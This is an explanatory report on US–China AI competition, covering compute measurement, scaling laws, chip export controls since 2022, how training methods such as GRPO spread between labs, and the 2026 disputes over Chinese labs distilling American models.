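# Compute scarcity and algorithmic spillover in US–China AI competition

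## What the dispute is about

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and both build their most capable systems on specialised chips designed mostly by American companies. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese designer (Huawei). Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most advanced of these chips out of China through export controls, which require a licence to supply listed chips, tools or services to listed destinations or users. Chinese companies have still continued to release strong models.

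Some researchers and company heads hold that computing power for AI, or compute, sets the limit on how far Chinese AI can keep up with American AI. Others hold that better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Much of the disagreement arises because people count different things or have different uses of chips in mind.

### What AI developers do with chips

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. To train one, a developer feeds it trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions slightly. The developer usually then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the good attempts. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

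Before the training run that produces a released model, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips idle more often than in a final run.

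Companies also need chips to run a finished model each time it replies to a user, which engineers call serving, or inference. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's compute costs in 2025 were $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. A chip running inference cannot train the next model at the same time, so companies have to divide their chips between the two.

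### How to count compute

The compute used in a single training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some eighty times as much. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

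Denain and Wu give a formula for converting such figures into chip-hours and dollars. It divides the FLOP by the speed the chips reach in practice, which is a fraction of their peak speed, then multiplies the resulting hours by the rental price. They assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of peak during pre-training, the main stage in which the model learns from text, and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, the run in the example above would take about seven million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 and cost around $14 million. Ten thousand such chips would finish it in a month.

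Stocks of chips are measured in a different unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), because a fleet usually mixes several makes and generations. It expresses the fleet as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, now common in AI) by the H100's rate, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The world's accumulated stock had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

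The H100e is based on a chip's specifications, and a chip can be slower in use than on paper. The H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips, so it counts as roughly one H100e but does less work. The unit can also understate newer chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to serve AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. A chip's owner is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out, and Google DeepMind can use only some of the chips Google owns.

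### Scaling laws and algorithms

Compute became the centre of attention because its effect on model performance turned out to be predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In the standard form, loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) equals L₀ + a × C^(−b), where C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the error by the same proportion, so each further step takes ten times as much compute as the last.

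*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a similar curve to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With release period and developer held constant, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.79. At that rate, a model that scores 50% would reach about 69% with ten times the compute and about 83% with a hundred times.

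The same amount of compute can also yield very different models, depending on the method. In this dispute, "algorithm" is a loose term for such methods and covers much more than code. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's architecture, such as the transformer design that replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, after 2017. It also includes the training recipe, which sets the rule for adjusting the parameters and the size of each adjustment, and the division of a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2022, researchers corrected earlier advice on that division, which had favoured bigger models too strongly. The choice and cleaning of training data is a borderline case. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) follows the common "AI Triad" scheme, which treats data as a third input beside algorithms and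 compute. But a recipe for filtering text can pass between companies like any other method, so it belongs with algorithms when the contrast is with chips.

Researchers compare methods and chips on one scale by measuring how much compute an improvement saves. If a new method needs one unit of compute to reach what the old method reached with four, its compute-equivalent gain is four. Effective compute is the compute used multiplied by this gain. Mertens and colleagues estimated that methods in general use became 7.5 times as efficient between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the later period therefore had the same effective compute as a run of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier one. This suggests that a lab with a fifth of its rival's compute would match it if its methods were five times as efficient. Part of the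 dispute is whether a method's efficiency can be treated as a single number that holds for both small and large runs.

### Why chips and ideas behave differently as goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A chip is rival because it cannot run one lab's program while it is running another's. It is excludable because its maker can refuse to sell it and its owner can restrict access to the building where it is kept. Governments can count chips at a port and inspect them in a data centre, and Gupta and Reddie argue that this is much of the reason US policy came to focus on compute.

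Ideas are non-rival. If a lab in Hangzhou adopts a training method from a lab in San Francisco, the method still works just as well in San Francisco. Ideas are also only partly excludable, because a company can keep a method secret for a while but can't take it back once others know it.

Trained models fall in between. A model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, are a file that any number of people can copy and use at once. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can decide who uses the model and on what terms. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download and run gives up that control permanently, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists the impossibility of recalling copies as a drawback of such releases. Competitors can still copy some of a private model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on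 the answers the stronger one gives to users. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude in this way. A copied model still needs chips to run on, so even a free file is worth more to a company with more chips.

### The binding factor depends on the aim

A lab needs chips, methods, data, skilled people, money and electricity, and more of any of them would usually help. The binding factor is the input whose increase would most improve the lab's results, given what it has of the others. Calling chips the binding factor for Chinese AI therefore means that a Chinese lab would gain more from additional chips than from additional researchers or a better training recipe. The other inputs still matter, and the binding factor can change with what the lab is trying to do.

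A lab that wants to train the best model in the world needs a great many chips in one run, with fast connections between them because the chips must constantly exchange results. A lab with less computing power can train for longer, but if training takes too long, the model will be out of date before it is finished.

For a company that wants to serve many users, the fleet's total capacity and the speed of its chips' memory matter more than having the chips in one place. Nvidia reduced the processing cores in the H20, another chip for the Chinese market, but gave it fast memory, which suits it to inference. A shipment of H20s could relieve a shortage in serving but do much less for a lab that wants to train a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable released at the time. A technique that halves the computation per reply increases serving capacity as much as doubling the fleet.

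Discovering new methods takes many experiments, most of them far smaller than a final training run, and people who choose them well. A lab that follows others can skip some of this work because it already knows what worked. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that final runs used 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI, but only 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. They draw no firm conclusion because the comparison covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

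### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, has changed the rules on AI chips for China repeatedly. In October 2022 it restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, along with equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The bureau restricted these too in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, then in August approved sales on condition that it receive 15% of the proceeds. The bureau took a larger step in January 2026, when it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The Institute for Progress,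 an American think tank, calculates that the H200 exceeds the control threshold for processing performance almost tenfold. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that exports not reduce the production capacity available to US customers. Most recently, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 extended the controls to remote access, the use of chips in a data centre abroad over the network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

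### Three positions

The first position is that the lab with more compute builds the better model, because methods spread so quickly that rivals soon use much the same ones. Several heads of Chinese labs have described their own situation this way. Mertens and colleagues similarly conclude from their statistics that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant in AI without superior access to compute.

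Those who believe that ideas will decide the competition expect good methods and well-chosen data to make up for the missing hardware. They point to strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on chips that complied with the export controls. Gupta and Reddie use the same example but make a narrower claim. They argue that limits on compute do little to stop an adversary from getting militarily useful systems, many of which are small and specialised. Someone could accept this and still think that chips determine who has the best general-purpose model.

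A third group doubts that the contributions of algorithms and chips can be separated. Labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods. Some methods also save a larger multiple of compute in larger runs, so a lab with few chips gains less from the same idea. Gundlach and colleagues found this for the change from LSTMs to transformers, which by their estimate accounts for most of the algorithmic progress they could trace. If they are right, no single figure can describe how much progress came from algorithms, because the measured size of an algorithmic gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured.

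## The argument that shared ideas leave chips as the lasting advantage

If rival labs soon use much the same methods, a lab can stay ahead only through something its rivals cannot copy. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, argued in 2020 that this would be computing power. In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he applied the triad of data, algorithms and compute to national security policy. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, he added that China did well in data and algorithms, and that policymakers were neglecting compute as a "point of leverage between nations". According to Gupta and Reddie, he thought the American advantage would last because few companies make advanced chips and governments can control who buys them.

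The argument has four premises:

1. New methods spread from the lab that finds them to its rivals within months.
2. A method that spreads helps every lab by the same factor.
3. A government can keep a rival country from getting all the chips it wants.
4. More compute goes on producing better models.

If all four are true, the country with more chips keeps the better models, however quickly methods improve.

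### Effective compute when methods are shared

Let C be the compute a lab uses and A the efficiency of its algorithms, so that its effective compute is E = A × C. If a leader (1) and a follower (2) use the same algorithms, A cancels out of the comparison:

E₁ / E₂ = C₁ / C₂

If two labs both adopt a method that makes training three times as efficient, the effective compute of each triples and the ratio between them stays the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likewise argues that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a method.

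Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, reached this result using money instead of chips. They describe an access effect, in which training a model to a given standard gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of images cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which developers with any given budget, including the largest, can train a better model than before. Chinese labs can therefore match the best American models of a year earlier while American labs stay ahead.

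In practice ideas take time to spread. Suppose the follower gets each method d years after the leader, and algorithms become a times as efficient each year. The follower's methods are then less efficient by a factor of a^d, and the gap becomes:

E₁ / E₂ = (C₁ / C₂) × a^d

The lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If the follower's effective compute grows g times a year, it grows by a factor of g^L in L years. Setting g^L equal to the gap and solving for L gives:

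L = ln(E₁ / E₂) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The follower gains from new chips as well as new methods, so g is the yearly growth of its compute multiplied by a.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a leader has ten times the follower's compute, both double their compute every six months (fourfold growth a year), and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher, uses the same threefold figure in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The follower's effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. With instant spillover, the follower's lag is ln(10) / ln(12) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If methods take six months to spread, the gap in effective compute rises to 10 × 3^0.5, or about 17 times, and the lag rises to about 14 months. Epoch AI has measured lags of four to 14 months, with an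 average of seven.

The six-month delay adds less than three months to the lag. It reduces the follower's efficiency by a factor of 1.7, but new chips and methods together offset that loss in under three months. Halving the chip gap from tenfold to fivefold would shorten the lag slightly more than removing the delay would.

Faster progress in algorithms also shortens the lag without changing the ratio. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same tenfold chip gap would produce a lag of seven or eight months. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that chips don't matter. Each month of lead means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster.

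The results change if the follower's chip supply grows more slowly than the leader's, because the gap then widens every year. The table's assumptions are that the leader's compute still grows fourfold a year, the gap starts at tenfold, and methods spread instantly.

| Yearly growth of the follower's compute | Lag at the start | Lag three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 11 months | 11 months |
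| 3 times | 13 months | 17 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 29 months |

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) projected this kind of divergence for developers cut off from better hardware. He estimated that by 2027, training on older, export-compliant chips could cost about ten times as much if the controls were fully effective. But he also expected these developers to trail the frontier by only two to three years, as long as algorithmic improvements stayed widely available. Chinese labs have stayed closer than that, and they have not had to rely on old chips alone.

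The future ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on Chinese chip production as well as American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Under strict controls, the American advantage reaches 17 times by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only five times if it grows well. Under a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the advantage is five times with slow growth and three times with strong growth. At the growth rates in the example, a 17-fold gap means a lag of about 14 months, and a threefold gap means a lag of about five months.

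*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models spillover as gradual catch-up rather than as a fixed delay. The follower does its own research and also closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, so spillover helps less as the gap narrows. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, yet it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. If it started equally far behind but had the leader's compute, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose the inputs to fit a scenario, so they are not estimates for the real countries, but the example shows that a lab can get most of its progress from copying and still lose considerable time because it lacks chips.

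### One big project or a whole country's chips

People who accept the argument disagree about which compute to count. Dotterrer calls the rapid spread of methods "idea fluidity" and concludes that it shifts the competition to compute, talent and speed of adoption. He points out that annual AI papers on the main preprint server rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025, and that open-weight models trail the best models by about three months. The three-month gap is only indirect evidence of how fast ideas spread, because a developer can also catch up through distillation or by buying more chips.

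The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also expects methods to leak. Labs study each other's papers and products and hire each other's researchers. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, yet its scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028. The lag is short because the group compares the largest single project in each country. It assumed that China would gather 10% of the world's compute in one national effort, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. At the illustrative rates, that gap would put China two to three months behind with instant spillover and five to six with a six-month delay, close to the group's own forecast. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether China concentrates its chips.

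Barath Harithas takes a similar view in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He thought China could already assemble clusters of about 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American ones at the time, despite having far fewer chips in total. He expected the shortage to hurt China later, because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030. If he is right, a country can keep up for years with smuggled, modified and domestically made chips and then fall behind quite suddenly.

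Lennart Heim argues that the advantage lies in total computing capacity. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this would not be decisive. A country with less compute can still build one competitive model by concentrating its chips, but it will have fewer frontier labs, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as remote employees, so that a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many in drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself. His tenfold figure looks high, since the accompanying chart gives the United States 77% of the compute and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six.

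Shared methods do not close this gap either, since producing each reply with less compute raises both countries' output by the same factor. Heim's version of the argument holds even if the best Chinese and American models turn out equally good.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further and argues that more chips also lead to better methods, because labs need compute to test ideas. It calls algorithmic improvements "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Anthropic thinks American labs could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US government stops chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from these measures. The paper cites an estimate that tighter rules would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. At the illustrative rates, that gap produces a lag of just under 12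 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. For the same gap to produce a lag of 24 months, Chinese effective compute would have to grow by a factor of only 3.3 a year, little more than the example assumes for algorithms alone. That would require China's chip stock to almost stop growing, or American methods to reach China much more slowly.

### Where the premises can fail

Labs may manage to keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. If secrecy works, the leader has an advantage in methods on top of its advantage in chips. The United States might then stay ahead by more than the chip ratio implies, but chips would explain less of its lead.

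The assumption that both sides gain equally could be wrong in either direction. Distillation favours the follower, since a lab cannot catch up by copying a model weaker than its own. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It sees less promise in the other ways to escape a shortage. Labs with little compute have a strong incentive to invent efficient methods, but richer labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying also goes both ways, particularly when Chinese labs publish their models. Gains that grow with the size of the training run favour the leader.

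The United States' ability to withhold chips depends partly on political will. In his 2026 policy recommendations, David Feith of the Hudson Institute calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" but warns that the advantage will last only if American and allied policy preserves it. Dotterrer is more doubtful. He writes that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because countries can withhold the materials from others. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial goods sold around the world, and he describes the controls on them as porous and short-lived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from sales to China, argues that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance when the United States could keep it dependent on American chips.

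Predictions that China would soon replace the missing chips have a poor record so far. In ChinaTalk's 2023 *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, Jordan Schneider thought China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. In 2025, Heim put China's best chips about four years behind the American state of the art, and even those contained parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made in breach of the controls.

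More compute may also stop bringing much benefit in some uses. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would add little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, further improvements in efficiency help only competitors still below it, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for direct competition, such as financial trading, where being slightly better than an opponent can bring most of the reward.

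### The case for adoption and cheap models

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks much of AI is already heading this way. He argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that models are becoming a cheap commodity, so the advantage goes to the country that uses them most widely. He says Chinese models released in early 2026 came within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and developers have built over 180,000 other models from them.

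Graylin also claims that the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. Two or three months is well below Epoch AI's average, and the lag could shrink even if the gap in chips stayed the same. He also notes that in April 2026, four of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, were Chinese. But OpenRouter may not reflect overall use, since most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably do so elsewhere, as Epoch AI observes.

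Heim's argument assumes that a country needs a large stock of AI chips to use AI widely. Graylin's best argument against this is his claim that small Qwen models now perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier and can run on an iPhone. Users then supply the computing power themselves, on devices that no export control covers. Gupta and Reddie give the military example of Ukraine, which uses small models on processors about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. The number of data-centre chips in a country therefore matters much less for tasks that last year's models do well enough, though Heim's reasoning still applies to long tasks that need the newest models.

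Chinese models can also run on chips that China does not own. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. An American lead in data centres therefore does not guarantee that American models will lead in other countries' markets.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" plan in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept models one to two years behind in the meantime, and try to win on applications.

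In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that events had confirmed the importance of compute but that a lead in it only buys time. He distinguishes the contest to build the best models, where compute helps most, from the contests to win foreign markets and to use AI in national security. As a warning, he cites the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War but Germany used more effectively at the start of the Second.

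## How ideas and abilities pass between American and Chinese labs

Labs learn from one another's papers and published models, from staff who change jobs, and from the products their rivals sell. Distillation also gives them some of a rival model's abilities, but not the methods used to build it.

### Papers, weights and people

A published paper makes a method available to every lab at once, but it usually leaves out the training data, the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and most of the failed experiments. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights, and about a year passed before another developer announced a comparable model. The main idea was public from the start, so the delay came mostly from engineering and the cost of chips.

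Open weights pass on more, because another lab can read the model's architecture from the accompanying code and adapt the model with further training. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that other developers had made from them. The best adapted models repeatedly matched or beat the originals in every size class. But weights do not show how the developer chose its data or training settings, so a lab with a copy of the model may still not know how to build the next one.

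Researchers who change labs take with them much of what papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, joined the Chinese company Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist. Such moves seem to be the exception. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Some knowledge is also stolen. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets.

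A released product reveals the least about method, but it tells rivals at once that an approach works.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 on 12 September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Charts in the announcement showed accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the practice problems or the rewards, and users saw only a summary of the reasoning.

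DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's preview, it published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1.

DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had published in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1. It still had to find out which rewards to use, what model to start from and how to order the training. It began with V3, a large model it had just trained on text, and gave it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. It rewarded correct answers in the right format and supplied no worked examples. This training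 produced R1-Zero and raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, the researchers therefore started with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, and then applied reinforcement learning again. They also reported that two approaches had not worked for them: scoring every step of the reasoning with a separate model, and searching through a tree of partial solutions as chess programs do. Any lab that read the paper could avoid using its own chips to test these two approaches.

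Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, published a reasoning model and its method in the same week as R1. Like R1's, the method used no step-by-step scoring or tree search. The similarity between the two labs' methods suggests that OpenAI's hint was most of what a strong team with a good base model needed.

According to Caixin Global (2026), three US security agencies alleged that DeepSeek had been collecting answers from American models since late 2024 to make training data for R1, and that its claim to have used little compute was therefore false. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although V3's web text could have included AI-written answers. DeepSeek has not released the 800,000 training examples, so outsiders cannot check. Copying is a weaker explanation for R1-Zero,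 which learned from rewards for correct answers. Within a week of the paper's first release, a team at the University of California, Berkeley produced a similar effect on a simple number game with a small Qwen model from Alibaba.

### Chinese methods in American models

The Berkeley experiment was an American test of a Chinese method on a Chinese model, and larger American developers soon took up GRPO as well. In reinforcement learning, the trainer needs to know whether an answer was better than expected. The usual method before GRPO was to train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the reward. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and the program compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

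advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that GRPO samples 16 answers to a question, 4 are correct, and each correct answer earns one point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Developers no longer need a second model to estimate the expected score, which frees memory and computation. Nvidia used GRPO to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, both within four months of the release of DeepSeek's R1.

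Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. An ordinary transformer stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and uses them all to produce the next one. DeepSeek's version stores a compressed form and expands it when needed. Moonshot adopted the design for Kimi K2. American companies that adapt DeepSeek's weights inherit it, as the search company Perplexity did with R1 1776 in February 2025. There is less evidence that American labs have built it into their own new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use it.

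Some ideas pass between American and Chinese labs more than once. Keller Jordan, who later joined OpenAI, published a training rule called Muon in 2024. Moonshot found that Muon became unstable in large training runs, fixed the problem, trained Kimi K2 with the new version and published the fix in July 2025.

American companies also use finished Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen. In Chan (2026), *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, the clearest example of a method spreading involves two Chinese labs. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

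Jin and colleagues measured American use more broadly by searching the titles and abstracts of research preprints. American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese open models at about the same rate. US patents, however, often mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them in legal documents. The mentions in company research give this some support, though researchers often name a model only because they tested it.

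### Did the controls make Chinese AI more open?

In the same study, Jin and colleagues mainly examined whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in order to change it, on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further tightening in December 2024. They compared language-model projects with other projects, and Chinese activity with American activity.

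After the events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted chips.

The study sorts activity by time of day and counts everything up to hour 17 as Chinese. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group also includes the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 event, and that release could explain part of the rise. Four events are also very few for a statistical study.

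Jin and colleagues found a similar shift in research, with Chinese papers on saving compute and memory increasing relative to American ones after October 2022. But they compared the number of papers, not their share of each country's output, so general growth in Chinese AI research could have produced the same pattern. The study is consistent with the view that scarcity made open models more attractive in China, but it doesn't show that the controls caused the change.

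### How distillation works

Distillation does not depend on the owner's willingness to publish. It has five main steps:

1. The lab gets access to the stronger model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs have gone through resellers that run large networks of accounts.
2. It writes tens of thousands of tasks in the areas where it wants to improve, such as coding or the use of software tools.
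3. It collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
4. It removes wrong or badly written answers, often with automatic checks.
5. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word.

A lab can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts or to invent practice problems for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes all of these uses. The transfer can be quick. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

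Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, takes little compute. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion tokens, compared with the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Training on the copied text once would add about 0.1% to the compute used in the original training. The stronger model's owner also supplies the chips that generate the answers, so a lab that distils in effect rents some of its rival's compute.

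Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips and that export controls therefore limit it. This is true of the steps other than collecting another model's answers. A lab needs a strong base model before it can learn much from those answers, and reinforcement learning on the collected problems can use a great deal of compute. A chip shortage therefore probably limits what a lab can do with the answers more than how many it can collect.

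### Accusations and replies in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it identified the labs from technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

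The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in September, naming those four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

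China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation. That is correct, but it does not answer Anthropic's complaint, which was about false accounts and breaches of its terms.

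Some American companies also object to the campaign. In July, Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access to data. Nvidia has an interest in the success of open-model developers because it sells them chips, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in stopping cheaper competitors. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

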